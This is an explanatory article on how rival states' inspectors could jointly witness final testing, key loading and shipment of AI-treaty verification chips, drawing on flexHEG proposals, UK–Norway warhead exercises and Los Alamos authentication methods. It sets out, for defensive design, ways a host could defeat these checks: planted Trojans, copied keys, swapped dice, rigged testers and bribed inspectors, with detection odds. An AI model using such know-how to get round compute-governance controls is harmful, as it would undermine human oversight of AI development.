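# How inspectors from rival states could jointly witness the final test, sealing and shipment of verification chips

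## What a verification chip is and what happens to it after the factory

A verification chip is a security chip whose signed reports other states would use to judge whether a country is complying with a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). It would sit next to the processors that train and run large AI systems and report on what they do, for example that no training run has exceeded an agreed size. Two rival states would have to trust the same chip, although each could suspect the other of tampering with it. One proposed solution is joint witnessing, in which inspectors from both states would watch together as the finished chips are electrically tested, loaded with their keys, sealed in cases and shipped. No treaty of this kind is in force, and there is no public record of any state trying the procedure on such a chip.

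### The guarantee processor

One of the most fully described designs is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They argue that states competing in AI want proof that their rivals keep to limits, but an ordinary inspector would have to see so much that the inspection would reveal secrets, and no outside body exists that all the major powers would trust with that access. Their design replaces the inspector with a device. Each AI chip goes into a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the instructions and data that pass in either direction.

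The guarantee processor signs its reports with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody altered it. Many devices can pool their signed counts of arithmetic operations, so a state could show that it trained a model with fewer than some number of operations without disclosing the actual figure. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the private key and can also blow fuses in the AI chip, leaving the chip useless.

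The same hardware can merely report, or it can also block work that breaks a rule. If it enforces rules, someone must be able to change them, and that could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip to double-check the work of one of that chip's 192 computing units. It would also need a reliable clock and a source of random numbers. It could be a small extra die (a bare piece of silicon) in the AI chip's own package, part of the network card or a plug-in card. The designers of a dedicated processor can publish everything about it without exposing the AI chip's trade secrets. If it is made as a separate part, it also has its own final test, which inspectors could witness.

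### What each side fears

Suppose state A relies on reports from chips in state B's data centres and fears that B will forge them. If B holds a copy of a chip's private key, B can sign any report it likes on an ordinary laptop. If B slipped altered chips into production, those chips would sign false counts with genuine keys.

The number of compromised chips B needs depends on its goal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that breaking limits on AI development would take many, while running or adapting an existing model outside the rules would take only a few. Smuggling a powerful model out of the protected system might take just one. That last case is hard for any inspection scheme to prevent, because a check that would almost surely catch a thousand compromised chips can easily miss a single one.

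The state whose computers carry the chip fears spying and a remote off switch. A processor that reads everything going in and out of an AI chip would be well suited to spying if it had a hidden channel to the outside. The off switch could even be an official feature. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install a signed firmware update at a fixed interval, say every three months, or stop working, so anyone able to withhold the signature could halt a data centre. They propose separating the tamper circuit from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, and say a report-only configuration would give no state a new means of coercion. But a deliberate flaw in the chip would undo both assurances.

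Aarne and Petrie consider having each bloc make the hardware that guards the other's computers. They reject this for the guarantee processor because bloc A could plant flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict bloc B's chips. They are more open to putting two processors in every device, one from each bloc, and having the device lock down if the outputs differ. They guess that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. However, it seems that either bloc could still shut down the other's machines by making its processor disagree on purpose. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a risk of this sort when they discuss using several processors from different makers. A single chip that both states watched through production would avoid this risk, provided that both can come to trust the same chip.

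### From wafer to shipping case

Most chip designers don't own a factory. They hire a foundry to make silicon wafers, each holding hundreds or thousands of copies of the chip. A contract packaging and test firm then does nearly everything else, so the designer's staff may never handle a chip before the customer does. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China are among the largest packaging and test firms.

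| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Finished wafers | Wafers with a map of good and bad dice | Foundry or contract test firm |
| Dicing | Tested wafers | Separate dice; the bad ones go to scrap | Contract packaging and test firm |
| Packaging | Good dice and the carriers they sit on | Closed packages with electrical contacts | The same firm |
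| Final test | Packaged chips and a test program | Passes, rejects and a record for each chip | The same firm |
| Provisioning | Passed chips, keys, certificates, firmware | Chips with an identity and permanent settings | The same firm, with the designer's key equipment |
| Marking | Provisioned chips | Chips with part and lot numbers on the package | The same firm (some mark straight after packaging) |
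| Shipment | Marked chips in trays | Sealed cases and shipping papers | A carrier |

The changes inside the chip along the way are easiest to see in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Petrie and colleagues name as a possible basis for the guarantee processor. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a new chip starts in a raw state. From there it can only move to its first test state, and only when someone supplies a secret token that is the same for every chip. The chip records each change of state in write-once memory, so nobody can return it to an earlier state.

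OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes the manufacturing steps. At wafer test, a tester (an automatic machine that applies signals to a chip and compares the responses with a reference) supplies the token, adjusts the analogue circuits, runs the tests and writes an identity number into the die. It can then lock the chip for the journey to the packaging firm. There, a tester unlocks the packaged part, tests it again and logs the identity number with the result. Another one-way step shuts off the test circuits. The hardware accepts the chip's root secrets only after that step, and the firm can then give the chip an identity and load its factory firmware. A certificate for the new identity goes to a registry where later owners can look it up.

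Packaged test and key loading therefore tend to happen on the same equipment, perhaps within minutes of each other. For Caliptra, another open design, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the whole sequence as if it took place at final test, though it leaves the choice of stage to the integrator, the company that builds Caliptra into its own chip. This helps inspectors, who could see the chip receive its identity without leaving one room, though they would not have seen the wafer being made at the foundry or cut into chips.

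Suppose a lot of 10,400 packaged chips reaches a test site in state A. A lot is a batch of chips that a factory processes and counts together. State A is the host, the state that has the site on its territory or under its control, and state B is the inspecting party, the state that sends inspectors there. At final test, 10,050 chips pass and 350 fail. The inspectors take 50 of the passing chips for destructive examination. The other 10,000 leave in 100 cases of 100 chips, bound for data centres in both countries. Every chip should have failed, been taken for examination or been shipped, and 350 + 50 + 10,000 = 10,400.

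### What can go wrong after fabrication

Dies of the same size look much alike, and packaging hides them from view. Someone at the dicing or packaging stage can swap in a die that merely imitates the real chip, or one with a hardware Trojan (a hidden malicious change to its circuitry).

A test firm can also skip tests or alter the records. It might leave 40 of the 10,400 chips untested and copy pass results into the log for them. A firm might do this just to save money on test time, without considering the treaty, but someone else could still exploit the gap in testing.

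Extra keys are harder to notice, because a chip that holds one can pass every functional test. Someone who copies the private signing key as it is loaded onto the chip can forge the chip's reports from anywhere. Someone could also add a public key to the list that the chip checks before it accepts new firmware. Whoever holds the matching private key could then replace the firmware later and turn the chip into the spying device or off switch that the carrying state fears.

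Shipping a chip with its test access open would cause a similar problem. In OpenTitan's test states, the debug functions work and there are back doors into the permanent memory. Manufacturers need this access to find faults, but anyone who got hold of a chip shipped in one of these states could use it too.

Many of the 350 rejected chips may have failed for minor reasons and still work well enough for an attacker to practise on. Aarne and Petrie want failed devices sent to a trusted facility for destruction or dealt with in some equally verifiable way, and OpenTitan has a permanent scrap state that disables the chip except for a port that shows its state. Neither measure helps with surplus chips. If the packaging line makes 10,460 chips and its operator declares 10,400, the records will balance and nobody will have counted the other 60.

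### Two colluding stages

If only one stage is dishonest, a later stage might catch most of these tricks. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a method for analyzing what happens when stages work together. It divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. For a given threat, it identifies which stages could carry it out, then ranks groups of colluding stages on a scale from 0 to 10.

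In their hardware Trojan example, the designer, the integrator (who combines blocks from several sources into one design) and the manufacturer score 10 together. Without the manufacturer the score drops to 8, and without the designer to 6. The scores only rank the groups; they don't measure how much worse one group is than another. The groups rank this way because each stage has its own knowledge and access. A designer knows which input is so rare that no test will try it, and can make the Trojan wait for that input. A manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, which is easier to spot. Working together, they can also plant more Trojans, which makes it more likely that at least one goes undetected.

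In this example, Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert Trojan circuitry during testing, but they call the stage security-critical because a compromised test stage would let untested and infected chips through. They do not score collusion between a foundry and a test firm over a Trojan, but they count testers among the colluders in a second example, the theft of a chip's design. In that theft, testers contribute known pairs of inputs and outputs, manufacturers contribute wide experience of other designs, and users contribute a working chip. As in the Trojan example, the threat grows with each party that joins.

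The same reasoning applies to final test. Suppose somebody swaps 20 dice in the example lot, and an honest test would catch nine in ten of them. On average 18 fail, and 18 chips of the wrong design among the 350 rejects should prompt an investigation. If the test firm is involved in the swap, all 20 pass and the records look clean. This may not require two firms to collude, since one contract firm often does both the packaging and the testing.

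OpenTitan's security model does not rely on either the foundry or the contract test firm to keep the chip's secrets, but it does assume that the two will not collude to attack the step in which a chip proves to the key-loading equipment that it is genuine. That assumption is fair for two companies with different owners and reputations to protect, but poor when a single government can give orders to both, as state A might. With B's inspectors in the test room, A would need to do more than order its own firms to collude.

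### Authentication and certification

Nuclear arms control has names for the two kinds of doubt that arise in that room. Authentication is how the inspecting party checks that equipment gives true results, and certification is how the host checks that it is safe to use and leaks no secrets. In a warhead inspection, both apply mainly to the measuring instrument. The host brings out a closed container, a radiation detector takes a reading, and both sides need a true result that reveals nothing about the weapon's design. The warhead is then dismantled, so neither side needs it to work afterwards.

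With verification chips the tester takes the detector's place, and B must authenticate it while A must certify it. But the chips are measuring instruments too, and will produce reports for years inside the data centres of both states. Authentication and certification therefore become questions for every chip in the lot, and both states have to ask both, since each will rely on chips in the other's computers and carry others in its own. Petrie and Aarne do not use the arms-control terms, but they set similar design goals, asking for no back doors for surveillance or control, no deliberate flaws that would let insiders get round the guarantees, and a way for third parties to check that the system works as it should.

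This changes the host's incentives a little. A state that cheats on a warhead inspection risks only getting caught, but a host that plants a back door in a batch of verification chips may end up with some of them in its own machines if it cannot predict where each case will go. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle, because flexHEG's designers want their design to be public, while a warhead's must stay hidden. The host would still need to protect the keys, the test firm's methods and any other customers' products on the floor that day.

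### How far the idea has got

Most existing treaty proposals do not put inspectors in the room for the final test. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight of them and finds that three include inspections of chip factories and six include some form of production tracking. Jointly witnessed final testing is not among its categories, although these are broad enough that a proposal could include it without the comparison showing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes both a documented chain of custody along the supply chain and factory inspections with cameras and interviews. Aarne and Petrie come closest to joint witnessing, with independent testing of every guarantee processor and representatives of the rival blocs on site.

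The chip itself is also not ready yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reviews on-chip methods and lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms and concluded that the ones treaty verification needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering of computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the hardware would take another four years to become widespread enough.

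A more concrete design may come from the Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts. The lab's affiliates include James Petrie, who worked on the flexHEG proposals. The lab expected to release its first hardware governance design profile in late 2026, but no published profile had turned up by early December.

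## Agreeing who may be present and what they may see

The only published scheme for having rival inspectors monitor the production of such chips is part of the flexHEG proposals. Aarne and Petrie would give the job to an international body that member states staff or monitor, to the main member states acting separately, or to both. Cameras would run continuously in every plant involved in production, and each major bloc would keep, for example, one person on site at all times. The plants would strictly control entry and check their staff for links to intelligence agencies. Someone other than the manufacturer, ideally the international body or several member states, would test every chip, and each chip would be assigned to a test site at random. The machines in the chip factory could also be locked to the agreed design, so that making anything else would need approval from the international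 body's representative.

Aarne and Petrie want to publish these procedures. They argue that secrecy would gain little because the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know how the system works anyway. They would reward outsiders who find weaknesses, and would regularly invite teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the process. An attacker would have to get past several mostly independent layers of security, so they think even an imperfect version would probably stop production from being the easiest place to attack.

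The scheme leaves some questions open. If the plant is in state A, A holds most of the records on the plant's staff, and B can learn little about an A citizen beyond what A chooses to show. A's intelligence service is also the attacker that B worries about most. The scheme doesn't specify what the blocs' representatives may look at, or what they may do when they see something wrong. One person also can't watch a tester, a key-loading station and a store room at once.

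### Where to hold the test

A commercial test house already has the test machines and trained operators. It also has other customers, whose chips may be on the next machine, and it often packages the chips it tests. If Aarne and Petrie's rule about independent testing covers packaging as well as fabrication, a firm that packaged the chips could not test them. They would have to be shipped to a second firm, and that shipment would also need guarding.

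The alternative is a dedicated facility. In December 2011 the United Kingdom and Norway, which had been rehearsing inspections of nuclear warhead dismantlement together, put the idea to delegates from 13 other countries. As *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) records, the delegates recognised that existing plants were not designed for inspections and that inspections could disrupt routine work. They thought a dedicated facility might help, but that the cost might be prohibitive. A room for testing chips should cost far less than a building for dismantling warheads, but its expensive testers would sit idle if a treaty needed only a few lots a year. A middle course is to rent a separate room with its own door inside a commercial test house.

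Using a site in a neutral country would remove the host's advantage, since neither A nor B could give orders to the test firm, the police or the customs office. The three big packaging and test firms named earlier all run plants outside their home countries, so equipped sites probably exist. But both rivals would depend on a third government, and either might suspect it of favouring the other.

With one site per bloc, each state hosts the other's inspectors. Suppose a random draw sends half of the 10,400 chips to a site in A and half to a site in B. Suppose also that A has swapped 20 dice and controls the results at its own site. On average, ten of the swapped chips go to B's site, where an honest test that catches nine in ten would find nine of them. The chance that all 20 go to A's site is about one in a million. The random draw protects B only if A can't influence it, and it doesn't help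 with a flaw that both sites' tests miss.

Having a site in each state would also change the bargaining, because a host that turns inspectors away can expect its own inspectors to be turned away at the other site. That might keep both sides reasonable, or it might spread a quarrel from one site to the other. The running example has a single site in state A, which is the harder case for B.

### Torland and Luvania

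The fullest public record of how such access works in practice comes from the UK–Norway exercises. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, from helping Norway, which has none, to get them. The two were therefore a good pair for studying managed access, the agreed procedures that let foreign inspectors into a sensitive site without revealing its secrets. Four Norwegian research institutes worked with the British Ministry of Defence and its Atomic Weapons Establishment. VERTIC, a London non-governmental group that studies verification, sent independent observers.

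The planners invented two countries, the Kingdom of Torland and the Republic of Luvania. Torland had nuclear weapons and had declared that it would dismantle its last ten, gravity bombs of a type called Odin. Luvania had none and would send inspectors to watch the dismantling of one bomb. For the first two exercises, Norway and the United Kingdom swapped their real roles, so Norway played Torland and the United Kingdom played Luvania. This kept British secrets out of the exercises and let each team see the problem from the other side. A Norwegian nuclear site served as Torland's weapons laboratory, and the bomb was a mock-up with a radioactive cobalt source inside.

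In December 2008 the Luvanian team made a familiarisation visit, touring the buildings and then negotiating what it could do when it returned. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) gives VERTIC's view of the bargaining. Torland liked to agree "in principle", which let it back out later. It refused a request to measure the bomb outside its container because it suspected a trick, and the inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape. Torland also ruled that the whole visit would be cancelled if any inspector failed to hand over a forbidden item, and that an inspector who left during part of the visit could not rejoin the team for that part.

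The resulting agreement was too vague in several places. The planners held an extra meeting outside the game to fix it, but many of the British players later admitted they hadn't read the minutes.

The monitoring visit followed in June 2009. According to *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010), the two governments' account, Torland asked for a short CV from every inspector and checked identities each time the inspectors entered the high-security area. They gave up phones and watches, notionally changed into clothes that Torland supplied, and went through a metal-detector search. Escorts stayed with them inside. Covers hid sensitive objects, and markings showed where the inspectors could not go. Torland issued numbered notepads and pens at the entrance, collected them at the exit and read every note before releasing it.

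Torland also supplied all the equipment in the high-security area, including a jointly designed information barrier that showed only a green or red light. Outside that area, the inspectors had their own work station, where they could use their own equipment, analyse data, write reports and negotiate with few restrictions. Both teams met there each morning to go through the day's plan.

### What went wrong

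The agreement for 2009 required Torland's staff to take every measurement while the Luvanians watched. Because of a misunderstanding, the inspectors took them all instead, and Cliff and colleagues conclude that Torland lost control over a major part of the process. Torland also had too few people. Its facility staff had to escort the inspectors and help them with their work at the same time, and some were confused about which job was theirs. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, and some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised. One employee who had not been briefed pulled on a sealed door.

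Norway's site was not high-security, so the planners moved the next exercise to the Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, with the United Kingdom playing Torland and Norway playing Luvania. This time they told the host team to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The Norwegian team included people who had worked as inspectors for the chemical weapons treaty body or for nuclear safeguards.

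The inspectors arrived expecting a full briefing and plans of the buildings. Torland refused to provide any plans, saying the layout was part of the site's security. It also banned satellite positioning and wouldn't discuss the transport of the weapons or the construction of the container. It let in four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes, citing explosives and radiation rules. The official account, also called *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative*, acknowledges that Torland also set these limits because small groups on short visits were easier to manage.

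The two teams had also understood the word "facility" differently. The Norwegians meant the room that held the container, while the British meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing, so changing took up much of the inspection time. The teams had a misunderstanding about the building's purpose too. The inspectors left with a general idea of the place, but they couldn't identify routes by which someone might divert material, and they didn't know how the work there fitted into the rest of the dismantling. They had much less confidence in their results than the 2009 team.

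*The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) reports that Norwegian participants saw the 2010 exercise as a turning point because it convinced them that the security problems their British partners kept raising were real. Plant also notes that British and American teams did much more work of this kind with less publicity, including a monitored dismantlement in 2011 that used real fissile material. The United Kingdom hosted a four-nation exercise called LETTERPRESS in 2017, but its organisers have published no detailed report.

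The exercises are weaker evidence about cheating, because the two countries are allies and, as Cliff and colleagues point out, nobody practised evasion in the 2008 and 2009 visits. The mishaps happened between people who wanted the inspection to succeed. A host that meant to cheat could cause the same mishaps deliberately, and the inspectors would struggle to tell the difference.

### Terms to settle before the first lot arrives

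In 2015 the UK-Norway Initiative concluded that unplanned visits are unlikely to achieve much, since a nervous host will restrict them heavily. Both sides should agree on definitions, rights and step-by-step procedures beforehand, probably over several visits. The host may also need its own regulators to approve changes to how the site works, which can take a long time. The table lists possible terms for the chip test site in state A, based on problems encountered in the exercises.

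| Matter to settle | What happened in the exercises | Possible term for the test site |
|---|---|---|
| What the site is | The teams meant different things by "facility" | Both states sign a floor plan that names every room, door and machine |
| Time | Changing clothes used up inspection time | The clock starts when the inspectors reach their posts |
| Who touches equipment | Inspectors took measurements that the host should have taken | The test firm's operators run the machines; inspectors watch and may ask for a repeat |
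| Numbers | Inspectors outnumbered hosts | Inspectors enter only when enough escorts are free, and escorts have no other job |
| Notes | The host read every note before releasing it | The host may black out only what falls under an agreed list, and both sides keep a sealed copy of the original |
| Covered objects | Covers could have hidden material from the inspectors | Nothing in the room stays covered, and other customers' work goes elsewhere |
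| Safety limits | Safety rules cut numbers and time | The host lists its limits and the law behind each one before the visit |
| Other staff | An employee whom nobody had briefed disturbed a seal | Everyone with a key to the area gets the same briefing |

Safety rules deserve their own line in the agreement because, as Cliff and colleagues warn, a cynical host might use them to keep inspectors away from sensitive areas. Inspectors can ask to see the rules months ahead, since they can't easily dispute a fire regulation on the day.

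The secrets at the chip test site belong mostly to the test firm. One is the test program, the file that sets which signals the tester applies and which responses it accepts. The program contains the firm's know-how, and it would help an attacker by showing which faults the test doesn't check for. Both states will want to read the program for the treaty chip, so the firm will have to show it to them, but it can reasonably keep its programs for other chips secret.

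Firms also guard their yields, the share of chips that pass, because yields reveal something about costs and quality. The inspectors have to account for every chip, so they will know that 10,050 of 10,400 passed, a yield of 96.6%. The host has to disclose the yield of treaty lots but not of any other product.

Whether the treaty chips have a separate room determines whether the other customers' work is the easiest secret to protect or the hardest. In a shared room, an inspector could see who is buying what from the trays, labels and names on shipping papers. Covering these isn't a good solution, because the covers could also hide a tray of swapped chips.

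Facts that are harmless alone can become sensitive together, as the UK-Norway Initiative noted after 2009. If an inspector sees one tester finish 250 chips an hour and walks past 40 similar machines, they can estimate that the hall handles roughly 10,000 chips an hour, or 240,000 a day, which the firm might never have disclosed. The initiative advised hosts to consider agreeing to requests only provisionally until they have seen all of them together. A separate entrance would also help by keeping inspectors away from the other machines.

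B would send A a list of its inspectors in advance, with CVs, and A could object to names on it. With an unlimited veto, A could reject every inspector B proposed, so the treaty could cap the number of refusals. A should assume that every inspector will report to B's intelligence service, whatever the CV says, so its protection has to come mainly from controlling what inspectors can see and take away.

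### The two-person rule

The US armed forces have long required two people to be present wherever one person alone could do great harm. For nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any task in a "no-lone zone", so that nobody acting alone can carry out an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure. Each person must be certified by a programme that screens people for reliability, have completed the required training and be assigned to that particular task. Each must also know the task's safety and security requirements and be able to spot a wrong act promptly.

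A person who doesn't understand the work therefore can't be the second member of a pair. The guard at the door may not pair with someone inside the zone, and two people who hold only interim certificates may not pair with each other. An unqualified visitor may come in for a specific job, but only with a qualified pair as escort.

The Air Force counts it as a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happened. A team member may step out of sight if the place gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is and why. Anyone on the team who sees a wrong act must act immediately to stop it.

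Much the same rule covers codes and cryptographic keys. The 2010 glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) defines "two-person control" for the codes and devices used in nuclear command. At least two authorised people must keep them under continuous watch, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. "Two-person integrity" is a similar rule for storing and handling other sensitive items, and a U.S. Air Force instruction applies it to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. According to *Two-Person Integrity*, a US military training text, two authorised people are always present when anyone handles key material, and the containers have two combination locks. Nobody may hold both combinations.

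### When the two people work for rivals

The American rule assumes that both people serve the same government, which has screened them and wants them to follow the procedure. The main remaining danger is that they collude. If one works for A and the other for B, they are much less likely to collude, because each one's government would treat it as a serious betrayal.

The Air Force allows foreign nationals into its two-person teams at allied bases in NATO, where the host nation runs an equivalent reliability programme. Rival states would not accept each other's programmes as equivalent, so each would have to certify its own people, and the other could do little more than confirm who they are.

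The pair protects B less than the original rule was meant to, because A's inspector may be under orders to cheat. B can therefore rely only on its own inspector to guard the chips. To have a second observer it can trust, B needs two of its own people at every post.

Inspectors from only two rival states also don't protect anyone else, since A and B might agree to put a back door in chips bound for a third state. Aarne and Petrie see the same limit in their idea of putting a processor from each of two rival blocs in every device, because outsiders could trust the device only if they trusted the blocs not to collude.

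Obstruction becomes more likely when the inspectors are rivals. The duty to stop a wrong act works well among colleagues, but it also gives a rival a way to halt the work. An inspector from B who wants to delay A's data centres can find something wrong with every tray. Ten half-hour stops a day would shut a round-the-clock site for five of its 24 hours. The host can obstruct just as easily, for instance with a fire drill.

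One remedy is to stop only the suspect chips, not the whole line. An inspector who objects to a tray could have it put in a store with two locks, one controlled by each state, while work continues on the other trays. A joint panel would then rule on the objection within, say, two days. This wouldn't work if the inspector objects to the tester itself, since every later result depends on it.

The rule also makes spying more likely, because it requires foreign witnesses to understand what they are watching. An inspector who knows enough to recognise a wrong test procedure can also learn a great deal from watching the tests.

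### Bribery, fatigue and unequal expertise

If a post has one inspector from each state, State A already controls its own and has to bribe or blackmail only the one from State B. If one inspector in 50 would give in, A could compromise 2% of such posts. With two inspectors from B at each post, the figure falls to 0.04% if their chances of giving in are independent, which may not be true of two people who share a flat in a foreign city for a year.

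Assigning posts at random at the start of each shift protects the chips only when A can't wait for a bribed inspector to be assigned the right post. In a team of 17, that inspector has only a one in 17 chance of being at a particular post on a particular shift, but someone who works five shifts a week at four posts will be at the tester about once a week. A can't wait if, for example, it has already mixed the swapped chips into a lot due for testing that night.

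Long postings carry a milder version of the same risk. Hosts and inspectors grew friendlier over the week in 2009, and the UK-Norway Initiative notes that this also happens in real inspections. Friendliness can build trust, but the inspectors have to keep their professional distance. B could limit each tour to a few months, but it would then lose people just as they had learned the job.

Watching a machine sort chips is dull, and anyone planning a swap can wait until B's inspector is tired, for example at four in the morning after watching 3,000 chips go by. Breaks are a problem even when inspectors are alert. If B's inspector leaves for ten minutes, A's witness is alone with the chips, which is already a violation under the Air Force's definition. Either work at the post stops during every break or a relief inspector takes over. Cameras can cover short gaps, but someone has to watch the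 recordings, which is just as dull.

A diplomat without technical training can count trays but won't notice if the operator loads last month's version of the test program. The Norwegian inspectors in 2010 found warhead work unfamiliar despite their experience with other treaties. Witnesses from both states would need to train on the same model of tester and complete several full rehearsals. Cliff and colleagues recommend dummy runs for the host's staff as well, before any visiting team arrives.

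Knowing too much can also disqualify someone. The U.S. Department of Defense bars people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers how to bypass a weapon's safeguards against unauthorised use, from two-person teams that could gain access to a weapon. By the same logic, B's best chip attackers shouldn't stand at the tester, though they are the people most likely to spot a subtle trick. B could keep them at the inspectors' own work station, where they could study the records and answer questions from the floor. This would slow B's response, since a suspicious act might be over before the specialists hear about it.

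Several of these rules apply at once when a tester breaks down at night, because the engineer who comes to repair it is an outsider who needs to open the machine. Under the American rule, a qualified pair must escort the engineer, which here means one person from each state. If nobody is in reserve, the pair must leave another post, and work there must stop.

### How many inspectors

Suppose the site in A has four posts: the incoming count, the tester, the key-loading station, and the store for passed and rejected chips. It runs three eight-hour shifts, and each state keeps one witness at each post. Each state then has to fill 4 × 3 = 12 shifts a day, or 84 over a seven-day week. If each inspector works five shifts a week, each state needs 84 ÷ 5 = 16.8, or about 17 inspectors.

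| Arrangement | People on duty per state, each shift | Person-shifts per state, each day | Inspectors per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative per bloc on site | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| One witness per state at each post | 4 | 12 | 17 |
| The same, with one relief inspector | 5 | 15 | 21 |
| Two witnesses per state at each post | 8 | 24 | 34 |

These figures leave out the specialists at the work station, the interpreters, and cover for holidays and illness. If inspectors are away 15% of the time, 20 are needed instead of 17. A needs more people than B because it must supply escorts as well as witnesses, and having the same staff do both jobs caused problems in 2009. Adding one escort to every shift would take five more people.

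Aarne and Petrie suggest the first row as an example for a production plant. It is cheap and could work if the representative's job is to walk around, check the cameras and call for help, but it can't satisfy a two-person rule at four posts. The last row gives B a second witness at each post, but it costs twice as much and puts 16 witnesses in the room with the operators, which a host could fairly object to on safety grounds.

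If treaty lots are tested for only a few days each month, B could send a travelling team of 12 and a few reserves instead of keeping 17 people abroad. But A would then have weeks alone with the tester between visits.

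## Obtaining test equipment that both sides trust

If state A had the tester to itself for weeks, it would have time to tamper with the machine that determines which chips pass. A production tester is a cabinet of computer-controlled instrument cards, with a robot called a handler that presses each chip into a socket. An inspector sees only the chip going in and coming out, and perhaps a line of text on a screen.

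Someone who controls the tester can cheat without handling the chips. A few extra lines of software could recognise swapped chips by their odd response to a particular signal and report them as passes. The tester can also spoil good chips, because at this stage it adjusts their analogue circuits and may write to their permanent memory. A slightly wrong setting on the circuit that produces random numbers might leave a chip with guessable keys even though it passed every test. A hidden recorder could capture the secret token that unlocks a new chip. The software could also fail good chips so that someone could retrieve them from the scrap. If only 330 of the 350 rejects in the example lot were faulty, the scrap would contain 20 good chips.

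Both states will rely on the chips, and A also worries that B's engineers might hide a recorder in any machine they handle, so each wants to open the tester and check it alone, with its own tools. But a private inspection is also a chance to tamper, so each side insists on having the last one. If B's engineers have the tester to themselves on Monday, A must check it again on Tuesday, and on Wednesday B has the same reason to ask for it back. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the same deadlock over radiation detectors.

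Usually one side builds the equipment and the other has to check it afterwards. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectors bring their own instruments and the host gets a chance to certify them. For some American warhead-measuring systems, the host built the equipment and the inspecting party often had very little chance to authenticate it. Using a tester that a firm in state A already owns would put state B in that weaker position. The Los Alamos paper *Information barriers and authentication* (2001) argues for working on authentication throughout development rather than leaving it until the system is finished.

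### The Los Alamos procedure

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose six steps that give both parties a private look without letting either undo the other's:

1. The two parties design the system together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies, checking that none of them can leak its secrets.
3. The inspecting party picks one copy at random for use and one or more others to take home. The remaining copies become spares, under the seals of both parties.
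4. The inspecting party examines the copies it took home, for as long as it likes and with any test it likes.
5. Both parties test the selected copy on site to see that it works.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host was the last to examine the copy in use privately, and the inspecting party has taken apart other copies of the same equipment. The host can't rig only the copy that the inspectors will rely on, because it doesn't know in advance which one that will be. The inspecting party is never alone with that copy, so it can't plant anything in it.

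All of this depends on the selected copy staying as it was when the inspecting party drew it, which is hard to ensure in a building that A owns. Two years earlier, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues had warned in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection is not a cure-all. They pointed out that it moves the checking to a better time and place, but somebody still has to do it, and the parties must also prove that nothing has changed since the draw.

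### The odds of getting a rigged copy into use

The Los Alamos papers don't give the odds of detecting a rigged tester, but they are easy to work out. Suppose A and B build ten copies of a tester, and A secretly rigs some of them. B draws one to use and three to take home and examine, and the other six go into storage. B always finds the rigging in any copy it examines.

If A rigged two, B has a 2 in 10 chance of drawing a rigged copy for use. B then misses the other rigged copy if it is among the six spares rather than the three that B examines, which has a chance of 6 in 9. The chance of both is 13%. In general, if the host rigs *r* of *N* copies and the inspecting party examines *m*, the chance that a rigged copy goes into use undetected is (*r*/*N*) × C(*N* − *r*, *m*) / C(*N* − 1, *m*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

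| Copies A rigged, out of ten | B uses a rigged copy and doesn't find out | B finds a rigged copy | B uses an honest copy and finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 71% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% | 2% |

A does best to rig two, but even then it is four times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. Those are poor odds for a state that wants the treaty to last. However, one tester may check every lot for years, so even a 10% chance that it is rigged is uncomfortable. Spares add to the risk. If A rigged one copy, the chance that B has relied on it at some point rises to 20% when the first spare replaces a broken tester.

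If A rigs only one copy and that copy is in use, examining more of the others doesn't help, because none of them is rigged. Building more copies without examining more doesn't help much either. With 20 copies and three examined, A's best chance falls from 13% to just under 12%, which A gets by rigging five. With six of the 20 examined, it falls to 7%.

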